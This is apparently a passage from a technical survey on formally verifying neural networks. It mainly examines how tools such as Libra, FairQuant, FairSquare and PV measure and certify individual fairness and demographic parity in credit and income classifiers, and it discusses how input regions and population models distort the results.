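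Researchers can also choose the region more carefully. In an example with five distance readings, Marzari and colleagues define an obstacle ahead as small readings in the middle three directions and nearly clear space at the edges, which describes a single solid object. CROP starts its boxes from simulator scans, so inputs in a small box are close to a realistic scan, although inputs in merged boxes are less close. If the room is known, a verifier can work with the robot's position instead. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) divides the workspace into parts suited to the lidar and computes a set of positions from which the robot is safe. Every scan it considers belongs to a real position, but the result holds only for that room.

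For mapless robots, one check that takes little compute is to record the scans from simulated runs of all the candidate policies, keep those that fall in the property's region, and run every candidate on all of them. If the resulting ranking agrees with the one from the violation rates, the artificial scans probably did not distort the ranking. This check would not have explained the 84.9 collisions in the 23-input study if they happened outside the five regions. Finding collisions outside the regions requires counting collisions over whole runs and looking up which scans came just before them.

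## Income and credit classifiers: the share of possible applicants treated unfairly

Banks, employers and courts keep tables of people's attributes, and a small network trained on such a table predicts, for example, whether a person will repay a loan. The network's input region contains every possible applicant, meaning every combination of attribute values that the table allows, including many that never occur. Two verifiers report how much of this region a network treats unfairly. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) introduced Libra, and *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) introduced the tool of that name.

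### The four datasets

Most of this work uses the same four public datasets. The record counts below come from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Records | What the network predicts | Inputs, FairQuant | Inputs, Libra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | income above $50,000 a year | 13 | 23 |
| German credit | 1,000 | good or bad credit risk | 20 | 17 |
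| COMPAS | 6,172 | risk that a defendant reoffends | 6 | 19 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | whether a client takes out a term deposit | 16 | not used |

The input counts differ partly because the networks encode the data differently. Libra's networks have a separate input for each category, so an occupation becomes a row of zeros with a single 1. FairQuant's networks seem to take each column as one number.

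### Individual fairness as a property of pairs

A classifier f satisfies *individual fairness* if it makes the same decision, f(x) = f(x′), for any two inputs x and x′ that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. Urban and colleagues call this condition causal fairness. Demographic parity instead compares approval rates between whole groups, which requires a model of the population.

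A combination of unprotected attributes is unfair if changing the protected attribute can change the network's decision. The violation rate is the share of combinations that are unfair. Unlike the properties in the earlier cases, this one compares two inputs, so a verifier has to analyse the network twice.

A network that refuses every applicant is perfectly fair by this definition. When a protected attribute has more than two values, a combination of the other attributes is unfair if any two of those values lead to different decisions. Adding values can therefore increase the number of unfair combinations but never reduce it, so a rate for age is not directly comparable with a rate for sex.

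### How FairQuant splits the applicants

Kim and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that makes hiring decisions. Its inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and gender g, which is 0 for women and 1 for men. The network makes an offer if this output is positive:

0.2 · ReLU(2s + 0.5g + 1.2e) − ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e)

There are 5 × 6 = 30 combinations of score and experience, each with one woman and one man. FairQuant starts with all 30 in a single box.

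1. Bound the output over the box twice, once for women and once for men.
2. If both ranges lie above zero, or both below, certify the box as fair. If one lies above and the other below, every pair in the box gets different decisions, so count the whole box as unfair.
3. Otherwise, split the box along the input with the most influence on the output, estimated as the gradient times the width of the input's range, and repeat.
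4. From the fifteenth split on, also test up to ten random applicants from each undecided box. If the decision for any of them depends on gender, stop splitting and leave the box undecided. Stop after 20 splits in any case.

The first bounds run from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so FairQuant can't certify any combinations yet and splits on the interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, both ranges are positive, which certifies 12 of the 30 combinations, or 40%. A score of 3 adds another 20%.

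Running the network on the remaining 12 combinations shows that six are unfair, a violation rate of 20%. In all six, the woman gets an offer and the man doesn't. (One of the men has an output of exactly zero, which counts as a rejection.)

### How Libra finds the overlap

Libra makes two passes. The forward pass splits the unprotected inputs into boxes. It certifies a box immediately if the network can reach only one decision there, and passes it on if only a few ReLU units could be either on or off. It halves the remaining boxes until they reach a minimum size, then sets them aside.

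The backward pass starts from each decision and computes the region of inputs that leads to it. Libra then removes the protected attribute from these regions and checks whether they overlap. Suppose a network refuses loans above 10,000 to people over 60 and approves all other applications. Once age is removed, the refusals cover amounts above 10,000 and the approvals cover all amounts. They overlap above 10,000, so age can change the decision there. The overlap includes a 30-year-old who asks for 15,000 and is approved, because being over 60 would have changed the decision.

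Libra calculates the overlap exactly but estimates its size from a box drawn around each unfair region, so its percentages can be too high.

### Results and running times

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on 32 networks with 9 to 10,000 hidden units, on a machine with two processors. They compared it with Fairify, a yes-or-no verifier that Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan published in 2023, and gave both tools 30 minutes per network. The protected attribute was age for Bank and German, sex for Adult and race for COMPAS, each with two values.

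| Dataset | Networks | Certified fair | Shown unfair | Undecided | FairQuant's time | Certified by Fairify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 8 | 84% to 96% | 0% | 4% to 16% | 0.4 to 71 s | 1% to 77% |
| German | 5 | 33% to 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% to 67% | 0.3 to 32 s | 0% to 99% |
| Adult | 12 | 19% to 91% | 0% | 9% to 81% | 0.9 s to 8 min | 0% to 0.6% |
| COMPAS | 7 | 97.3% to 98.2% | 1.8% to 2.7% | 0% | 0.01 to 101 s | 80% for one, 0% for six |

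FairQuant is faster and certifies more, but outside COMPAS it never shows a whole box to be unfair, because step 4 stops analyzing a box as soon as a random test finds one unfair pair. FairQuant found tens of thousands of such pairs on some networks, yet its lower limit on the violation rate is zero for all 25 networks in the first three rows. Each network's violation rate could therefore lie anywhere from zero to its undecided share, so these limits cannot prove that any of the 25 is less fair than another.

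Sampling resolves most of the uncertainty that FairQuant leaves. Ma and colleagues drew 100,000 random applicants for each network they tested. Judging by their accuracies, two of these networks are probably the same as two that FairQuant tested. For the German network, FairQuant leaves 67.3% of possible applicants undecided, and the sampled rate of unfair treatment by age is 8.8%. For the Adult network, it leaves 9.3% undecided, and the sampled rate by sex is 0.65%.

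The two German networks with nearly perfect certificates (99.65% and 99.8%) have accuracies of 70.7% and 69.3%. Since 700 of the 1,000 people in the dataset are good risks, a network that always answered "good" would be 70% accurate. These networks probably give nearly everyone the same answer, which would make them fair but not useful for telling good risks from bad.

The COMPAS results are exact because the input region is tiny. The numbers of unfair pairs (11 to 17) and the percentages fit a total of 624 pairs, since 17 ÷ 624 is 2.72%. Running the network on every pair takes 1,248 evaluations, which would be far quicker than the 101 seconds FairQuant spent on the largest network.

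Urban and colleagues tested whether Libra finds bias they had deliberately added to training data. They made a version of the German dataset in which age had no effect on the outcome. In a second version, they gave bad credit scores to randomly chosen people aged 60 or over who wanted more than 1,000 euros, until 20% of the records had a counterpart of another age with a different outcome. They then trained eight networks on each version.

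| Loans | Median unfair share, fair data | Median unfair share, biased data |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 euros | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| above 1,000 euros | 6.72% | 23.41% |

The planted bias raises the unfair share where expected, but the share also varies widely among networks trained on the same kind of data. For large loans, networks trained on fair data treat 2.2% to 15.0% of possible applicants unfairly, compared with 4.5% to 33.2% for those trained on biased data. Because these ranges overlap, a single network's rate doesn't reliably show which data it was trained on.

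These networks have only 20 hidden units, but even with the fastest settings the slowest analysis took almost seven hours on 12 processor cores. On the Adult dataset, Libra finished no part of the whole input region within 13 hours for a network with 1,280 hidden units. When limited to single white blue-collar workers in private employment aged 53 or under, Libra covered 99.9% of the combinations for the same network in seven minutes. Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the analysed region matters more than the size of the network.

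### Age, years of education and sex

An invented loan network illustrates how these percentages are calculated. Its inputs are age (16 to 65), years of education (1 to 20) and sex. Age and education form 50 × 20 = 1,000 combinations, each of which can describe a woman or a man. The network approves everyone except women under 25 with 12 or more years of education. That exception covers nine ages and nine education values, so the network treats women and men differently in 81 of the 1,000 combinations, a violation rate of 8.1%.

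The violation rate counts every combination of inputs equally, including impossible ones such as a 16-year-old with 20 years of education. Children start school at about five, so nobody's years of education can exceed their age minus five. This rule excludes 45 of the 1,000 combinations, and the classifier treats all 45 unfairly. It treats 36 of the remaining 955 unfairly, so excluding the impossible combinations lowers the violation rate from 8.1% to 3.8%.

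The rate also depends on how an engineer sets up the columns.

| Set-up | Unfair combinations | All combinations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 81 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| Ages 16 to 90 | 81 | 1,500 | 5.4% |
| Ages 16 to 40 | 81 | 500 | 16.2% |
| Education in four levels (1–11, 12, 13–15 and 16–20 years) | 27 | 200 | 13.5% |
| The same levels, with age in three bands (under 25, 25–44, 45 and over) | 3 | 12 | 25% |

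The network treats every applicant the same way in all five rows. The choice between counting applicants and measuring volume also changes the violation rate, as it did with the coordinates of ACAS Xu. Kim and colleagues count applicants in their hiring example, but their algorithm multiplies the widths of the ranges. The box with scores of 4 and 5 is 40% of the region by counting and 25% by width. The whole network's violation rate is 20% by counting and 15.6% if score and experience can take any value in their ranges.

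Published shares also depend on how the input region is defined. In Libra's German test, loans up to 1,000 make up 4% of the region because the amounts in the dataset run from 250 to about 18,400. A single record with a loan of 40,000 would reduce that to under 2%. In the Adult dataset, people aged 53.5 or younger make up half of the region because the ages run from 17 to 90. White people would make up a third of a region with three race codes, but they are about 85% of the records.

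### Applicants who contradict themselves

Input regions based on real tables also contain many impossible combinations. The Adult dataset records education twice, as one of 16 labels and as a matching number from 1 to 16. A network with 13 inputs probably takes both, in which case about 94% of the combinations (15 in 16) describe somebody with two different levels of education.

Adult also has a column for family relationship, with "husband" and "wife" among its six values. The fairness check changes only sex, so it compares a man listed as a husband with a woman listed as a husband. A third of all combinations involve a husband or a wife, and in each of these comparisons one of the two people has a sex and relationship that hardly ever occur together in the data.

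For COMPAS, the total of 624 combinations would fit a count of prior offences from 0 to 38 and four yes-or-no columns (39 × 16 = 624). One widely used version of the dataset has columns like these, including "over 45" and "under 25". If FairQuant's networks use that version, 156 of the 624 combinations describe someone both over 45 and under 25, which is impossible. Any number of the 11 to 17 unfair combinations, from none to all, could be among those 156.

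An engineer can exclude such cases before measuring anything. Fairify's formulation allows constraints on the inputs, so it can include a rule such as "education is at most age minus five" directly. A tool that splits the input region into boxes could discard any box in which every point breaks the rule.

### Real records and possible applicants

For each network, Ma and colleagues twice measured the share of applicants treated unfairly, once among the 100,000 random applicants and once among the records in the dataset.

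| Dataset and protected attribute | Random applicants | Real records | Real ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 1.76% | 1.80% | 1.0 |
| COMPAS, race | 2.73% | 8.77% | 3.2 |
| COMPAS, age | 10.94% | 44.86% | 4.1 |
| Adult, sex | 0.65% | 2.74% | 4.2 |
| Adult, race | 0.53% | 4.15% | 7.8 |
| Adult, age | 3.65% | 21.64% | 5.9 |
| German, sex | 7.43% | 2.60% | 0.35 |
| German, age | 8.77% | 2.90% | 0.33 |
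| Bank, age | 6.67% | 1.12% | 0.17 |

The last column gives the average density ratio over the unfair combinations, which ranges from about a sixth to almost eight. On Adult, the uniform share greatly understates the problem because unfair decisions cluster in the combinations that are common among real people. On Bank and German, most of the unfair combinations are rare or impossible. For age, the Adult network has the lowest uniform rate of the four but the second-highest rate among real records.

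The records also represent future applicants imperfectly. The Adult data come from the 1994 US census, the networks were trained on most of the records, and the German figure for sex represents 26 people.

A repair can also lower one measure while raising the other. Ma and colleagues applied four repair methods to the nine cases. In six of the 36 results, the uniform share fell while the share among real records rose. For example, retraining on records with the protected attribute flipped reduced the uniform share for sex on German credit from 7.43% to 2.99% but raised the share among the 1,000 real records from 2.60% to 4.30%. In two other results, the uniform share rose while the share among real records fell.

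Neither share measures how many people the network harms. In the invented loan example, suppose one applicant in ten is under 25 with at least 12 years of education, and half of these are women. Sex then affects the decision for 10% of applicants, but only the women among them, 5% of all applicants, lose a loan because of it.

### Proofs of zero, unfair groups and comparisons

As with the repaired rocket controllers, a proof that no unfair combination exists holds for every distribution of inputs. It still holds if someone narrows a range or merges categories, as long as the network doesn't change. But FairQuant found unfair pairs in all 32 networks, so proving that there are none seems to require a network built for that purpose.

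*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from networks that Fairify has proved fair over the whole input region, and aims to keep them fair during training. Ma and colleagues change a trained network until it is provably fair to 100 chosen people and everyone who differs from them only in the protected attribute. Across the nine cases, this reduced the average share of all real records treated unfairly from 10.56% to 0.43% and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which searches for unfair pairs one path through the network at a time. It can prove that none exist if it checks every path, but larger networks have too many paths for that.

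Verifiers can also identify the groups that a network treats unfairly. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) divides the network's score into 20 bands of five percentage points and counts how many bands a person can reach when only the protected attributes change. On one Adult network, the paper's tool, HyFair, found people who could reach about 18 of the 20 bands through changes in sex, race and age alone. HyFair then fits a decision tree to the surrounding inputs to produce a rule describing the group. For this network, the rule covers unmarried people with certain employers and countries of origin who work up to 64 hours a week and have capital gains of at most 11,000. Retraining with such rules cut the number of unfair cases the search found from 2,245 to about 770.

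HyFair's certificates need more caution. Akash and colleagues write that it certified two Bank networks as fair, but in their comparison Fairify found violations on both. HyFair's solver may have run out of time on those networks without finding a violation.

Comparing models is reasonable when they all have the same columns, ranges and codes, as in Libra's test with planted bias. When choosing between two credit models, also running both on the same real records takes almost no extra time and shows whether their ranking depends on the impossible applicants.

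### Leaving the attribute out

A network that doesn't take sex as an input automatically passes the check for sex. Its decision can't change when sex changes, so its violation rate is zero even if it treats women worse than men.

Urban and colleagues give three reasons why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough. Other columns can stand in for it, as a postcode can for race. A group with few training records may get inaccurate decisions even if group membership is not an input to the network. And the attribute is sometimes needed, for example where a lender intends to treat older applicants differently above a certain loan amount. For the first problem, they suggest treating the stand-in as protected too, which Libra allows for any set of inputs.

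Protecting stand-in columns too helps, but someone has to know which columns they are, and many also carry legitimate information. In the Adult dataset, removing sex leaves "husband" and "wife" in the relationship column. Protecting that column as well catches a network that treats wives worse than husbands, but it also flags one that only treats married people differently from single people. The check therefore shows whether a network uses an attribute directly, but not whether women and men with different jobs, hours and family roles get loans at similar rates.

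## Income classifiers under a model of the population

A network that ignores sex can still approve far fewer women than men, if women and men differ in the columns that it does use. *Demographic parity* measures this gap directly, as a ratio of two approval rates:

ratio = P(approved | disadvantaged group) ÷ P(approved | advantaged group)

The network satisfies demographic parity if the ratio is at least some threshold, commonly 0.8. At that threshold, a network that approves 40% of men must approve at least 32% of women. US agencies use the same threshold in the four-fifths rule, which screens hiring procedures for possible discrimination. Demographic parity as defined here sets no upper limit on the ratio, so a network can favour the disadvantaged group by any amount and still satisfy it.

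Unlike individual fairness, demographic parity can't in general be proved for every distribution, because the ranges of the columns don't determine how many women or men have each combination of values. For example, a network might ignore sex and approve only some combinations. If all the women have refused combinations and all the men have approved ones, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0. If women and men are spread over the combinations in the same way, it is 1. A verifier therefore needs a *population model*, a distribution over people.

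### One hiring program and two populations

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduces the verifier of the same name with a short hiring program. The program hires every applicant who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience minus their college's rank is above −5. It does not use the applicant's ethnicity.

Suppose first that, in each group, college rank is uniform between 0 and 50 and experience is uniform between 0 and 20 years. The program then hires 30% of each group, so the ratio is 1. Any program that ignores the protected attribute gets a ratio of 1 when that attribute is independent of the other inputs.

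The paper's population model is still invented, but it includes a difference between the groups. College rank is normally distributed with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and experience is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. About 16% of applicants belong to a minority, and their colleges rank 5 places lower on average.

For the majority, experience minus rank has a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or 11.2, so 18.6% are above −5. For the minority, the mean is −20, and 9.0% are above −5. The top-five rule adds almost nobody to either group. The ratio of the minority's rate to the majority's is therefore 0.48, and the program, which passed under uniform inputs, fails at a threshold of 0.8 and at the paper's threshold of 0.9.

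Albarghouthi and colleagues repair the program by multiplying experience by five before subtracting the rank. The ratio rises to 0.95, which passes. But the repaired program hires 87% of the majority and 82% of the minority. Much of the improvement therefore comes from hiring nearly everyone. The program still refuses minority applicants about a third more often than majority ones.

### Bayesian networks as input distributions

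The simplest population model treats all the variables as independent. A *Bayesian network* can represent dependence between them, using a graph with one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Each node has a distribution over its variable's values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities, one from each node, gives the probability of a person's full set of values.

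In the hiring model, one arrow runs from ethnicity to college rank, and experience has no arrows. Consider the box of minority applicants with a college rank between 20 and 30 and between 5 and 10 years of experience. Its probability is

P(minority) × P(rank 20 to 30 | minority) × P(experience 5 to 10) = 0.159 × 0.341 × 0.341 ≈ 1.8%

Experience minus rank is at most −10 in this box, so the program refuses everyone in it. A verifier can add the 1.8% to the proven refusals of minority applicants.

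Instead of using a population model, one can count how many of the women and men in a dataset a network approves. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) objects that the dataset may not represent the population, and suggests that a government agency could publish a population model based on census data, against which every organisation would have to check its decision programs. This would provide a common standard, but the model would inherit any bias in its data.

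### From boxes to a verdict

FairSquare translates the decision program and the population model into one logical formula that describes, for example, all the random draws that produce a minority applicant who gets hired. An SMT solver, which finds values that satisfy formulas containing arithmetic, then searches for boxes that lie wholly inside the region the formula describes. These boxes, together with boxes from the formula's negation, give sound bounds on the region's probability, as in branch and bound.

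PV, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, instead runs their ProbabilityBounds loop in parallel for four probabilities:

- p₁, that a person is disadvantaged and approved
- p₂, that a person is disadvantaged
- p₃, that a person is advantaged and approved
- p₄, that a person is advantaged

The ratio is (p₁ × p₄) ÷ (p₂ × p₃). Its lower bound uses the smallest possible values of p₁ and p₄ and the largest of p₂ and p₃, and its upper bound uses the reverse. In the hiring example, p₂ is 0.159 and p₄ is 0.841. The other bounds in this table are invented to illustrate how the bounds lead to a verdict.

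| Round | Bounds on p₁ | Bounds on p₃ | Bounds on the ratio | Verdict at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 0.010 to 0.025 | 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.27 to 1.10 | undecided |
| later | 0.012 to 0.018 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.37 to 0.68 | unfair |

PV can stop at the later round, although the bounds on the ratio are still 0.31 apart. The time PV takes to reach a verdict therefore depends on how close the true ratio is to the threshold. If the ratio exactly equaled the threshold, PV might never reach a verdict, and Boetius and colleagues exclude that case from their proof that PV always finishes.

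PV also adapts its cuts to the type of each column. It rounds a cut through a whole-number column such as age, so that one box ends at 39 and the next starts at 40. For a category such as occupation, it separates one value from all the others. A normal distribution has no largest value, so PV splits an unbounded column at zero and then at points that double each time. The outermost box soon has so little probability that PV no longer needs to split it.

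### The same networks under three distributions

The FairSquare benchmark contains decision trees, support vector machines and small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, based on the Adult dataset. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which presents VeriFair, a sampling-based alternative to FairSquare, counts 39 pairs of a classifier and a population model. The fairness threshold is 0.85.

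*Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), an earlier paper on FairSquare, reports that the tool solved 32 of the 39 problems within its time limit and found 21 fair and 11 unfair. All the solved problems that used a population model with independent variables were fair. None of the decision trees takes a person's sex as an input, yet several were unfair under the other population models. One tree, DT4, was fair with independent variables and unfair under both Bayesian networks.

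Boetius and colleagues reran the three neural networks, which have only one or two hidden units. The inputs are age and years of education, and the largest network also takes capital gain. The three distributions are:

- independent normal distributions, with sex as a separate random draw
- a Bayesian network that links the variables, including sex
- the same network with a rule that lowers years of education to the person's age if they exceed it

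The rule excludes some impossible people, but it still allows a ten-year-old with ten years of education. All three distributions also give some probability to negative ages, so Boetius and colleagues tested a second version with every variable restricted to a realistic range.

| Inputs, hidden units | Distribution | FairSquare, time | PV, time | Verdict, all values | Verdict, realistic ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
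| 2, 1 | independent | 2 s | 2 s | fair | fair |
| 2, 1 | Bayesian network | 76 s | 4 s | fair | fair |
| 2, 1 | with education rule | 51 s | 5 s | fair | fair |
| 2, 2 | independent | 4 s | 2 s | fair | fair |
| 2, 2 | Bayesian network | 33 s | 4 s | fair | fair |
| 2, 2 | with education rule | 59 s | 6 s | fair | fair |
| 3, 2 | independent | 451 s | 2 s | fair | fair |
| 3, 2 | Bayesian network | over 900 s | 4 s | fair | unfair |
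| 3, 2 | with education rule | over 900 s | 5 s | fair | unfair |

The times are for the unrestricted version, which allows all values. Within realistic ranges, the three-input network is fair if the variables are independent and unfair under either Bayesian network. With the Bayesian network held fixed, it is fair if the population includes people of negative age and unfair if it doesn't. The proof of fairness for the unrestricted version is valid, but it applies to a population that can't exist. Boetius and colleagues list verdicts but not ratios, so the ratio may have moved only slightly across the 0.85 threshold.

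The three "independent" rows contain no information about the networks. Sex is not an input and is independent of the other variables, so the ratio is exactly 1 whatever the weights are. FairSquare took seven and a half minutes to verify this for the largest network.

The benchmark also includes a second notion of parity that compares only people aged 18 or over. PV solved each of the 18 problems with unrestricted values within a minute, and FairSquare solved 14 of them within 15 minutes. On those 14, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. But with realistic ranges, PV reached no verdict within 15 minutes on the problem that combines the three-input network, the education rule and the adults-only comparison. Boetius and colleagues suspect that this network has a complicated boundary between approvals and refusals in a region that contains many realistic people.

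### MiniACSIncome: from one input to eight

To test PV on larger problems, Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome from ACSIncome, a newer replacement for the Adult dataset. They sampled 102,621 people from the 2018 US census survey. The task is again to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, and each version of the benchmark has one more input than the last. The networks in the table have a single layer of ten units.

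| Inputs | Added variable | Possible combinations | PV, time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sex | 2 | 16 s | unfair |
| 2 | class of work | 16 | 41 s | unfair |
| 3 | education | about 380 | 121 s | unfair |
| 4 | weekly hours | 38,000 | 219 s | unfair |
| 5 | marital status | 190,000 | 367 s | unfair |
| 6 | race | 1.7 million | 675 s | unfair |
| 7 | relationship | 31 million | 1,314 s | unfair |
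| 8 | age | 2.4 billion | over 1 hour | none |

From four inputs to seven, the number of combinations grows 810-fold but PV's time grows only sixfold, by a factor of 1.7 to 2 for each added input. The eighth input, age, has 78 possible values and more than doubled the time. Doubling alone would have brought it to about 44 minutes. With four inputs, PV took about as long on larger networks, up to 10,000 units, but these were no more accurate and may not have had more complicated borders.

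Boetius and colleagues find that running the network on every combination is faster than PV for up to three inputs and slower from four on, when the combinations no longer fit into a single batch. Their enumeration may be slower than it needs to be. At the speed of Marzari and colleagues' random sampling (a million inputs in about 0.6 seconds), 31 million combinations would take about 19 seconds and 2.4 billion about 24 minutes. This comparison is rough, because Boetius and colleagues used a processor from 2013 and enumeration must also compute the probability of each combination.

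The "unfair" verdicts partly reflect actual income differences between men and women. In the test data, about 44% of men and 28% of women earn more than $50,000, so a network that predicted every income correctly would have a ratio of 0.64 and fail at a threshold of 0.8. The one-input network fails because it predicts a high income for every man and for no woman.

### Errors in the population model

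With 2.4 billion possible combinations and about 100,000 records, nearly every combination is missing from the data. Boetius and colleagues therefore fitted a Bayesian network, which needs only the conditional distributions. In this model, marital status depends on age only through three age bands, so a 17-year-old is as likely to be married as an otherwise identical 34-year-old. Boetius and colleagues write that the model matches the data "reasonably well" on single variables and pairwise correlations.

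The published accuracy figures allow a further check. *Recall* is the share of high earners the network identifies, and *precision* is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The approval rate is recall × (share of high earners) ÷ precision. PV proved that two of the roughly 20 larger networks with four inputs are fair.

| Hidden units | Women approved, test records | Men approved, test records | Ratio, test records | PV's verdict under the Bayesian network |
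|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 28% | 47% | 0.59 | fair |
| 3,000 | 32% | 49% | 0.66 | fair |

Unless the benchmark uses a threshold far below the usual 0.8, both classifiers fail on the real records but pass under the Bayesian network. In that case, the Bayesian network probably understates some difference between women and men that affects the classifiers' decisions, such as hours worked. PV's proofs can still be correct, because they concern the people the Bayesian network generates.

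A missing arrow can cause an error of this kind. For example, deleting the arrow from ethnicity to college rank in the hiring model raises the ratio from 0.48 to 1. The estimates for an arrow can also be wrong, particularly for small groups with few records. A population model built from a census describes working people in general, who may differ from the people who apply for a bank's loans.

Populations also change after the model is fitted, so a guarantee proved from 2018 data can stop holding even if nobody changes the network. Changes in the inputs affect demographic parity, for example if more women work full time. Rising wages don't affect it by themselves, because the ratio depends on the network's decisions and not on actual incomes.

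A sensitivity check would vary the uncertain parts of the population model and record where the verdict changes. In the hiring example, the most uncertain number is probably the average gap in college rank, which the model sets at 5 places.

| Gap in college rank | Ratio, original program | Ratio, repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 places | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 place | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2 places | 0.76 | 0.98 |
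| 5 places | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 10 places | 0.20 | 0.89 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the original program fails if the gap is more than about 1.7 places, and the repaired program fails only if it is more than about 16. A fairly large error in the gap would therefore change neither verdict.

A more general check doesn't require knowing which part of the model is wrong. Suppose that, within each group, the model's probability for any set of people is off by at most d. If the model gives approval rates of a for the disadvantaged group and b for the advantaged one, the true ratio is at least (a − d) ÷ (b + d). It stays at or above a threshold t as long as

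d ≤ (a − t × b) ÷ (1 + t)

For the repaired hiring program and a threshold of 0.8, this allows an error of at most 7.2 percentage points. A network that approves 27% of women and 30% of men has a similar ratio, 0.90, but allows an error of at most 1.7 points. Networks that approve few people therefore need a much more accurate population model. Goubault and Putot's method for partly known distributions could in principle carry uncertainty about the population through the network, but its more precise version requires independent inputs, and people's attributes are rarely independent.

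Boetius and colleagues warn against fitting the population model to the data that trained the network, although their own benchmark does this. They recommend that domain experts build the model, and suggest that an auditor could also design it adversarially. For example, an auditor could list all the population models that fit the available evidence and require the network to pass under the worst of them. Checking each extra model should take little computation, because the verifier can reuse the boxes it has already settled.
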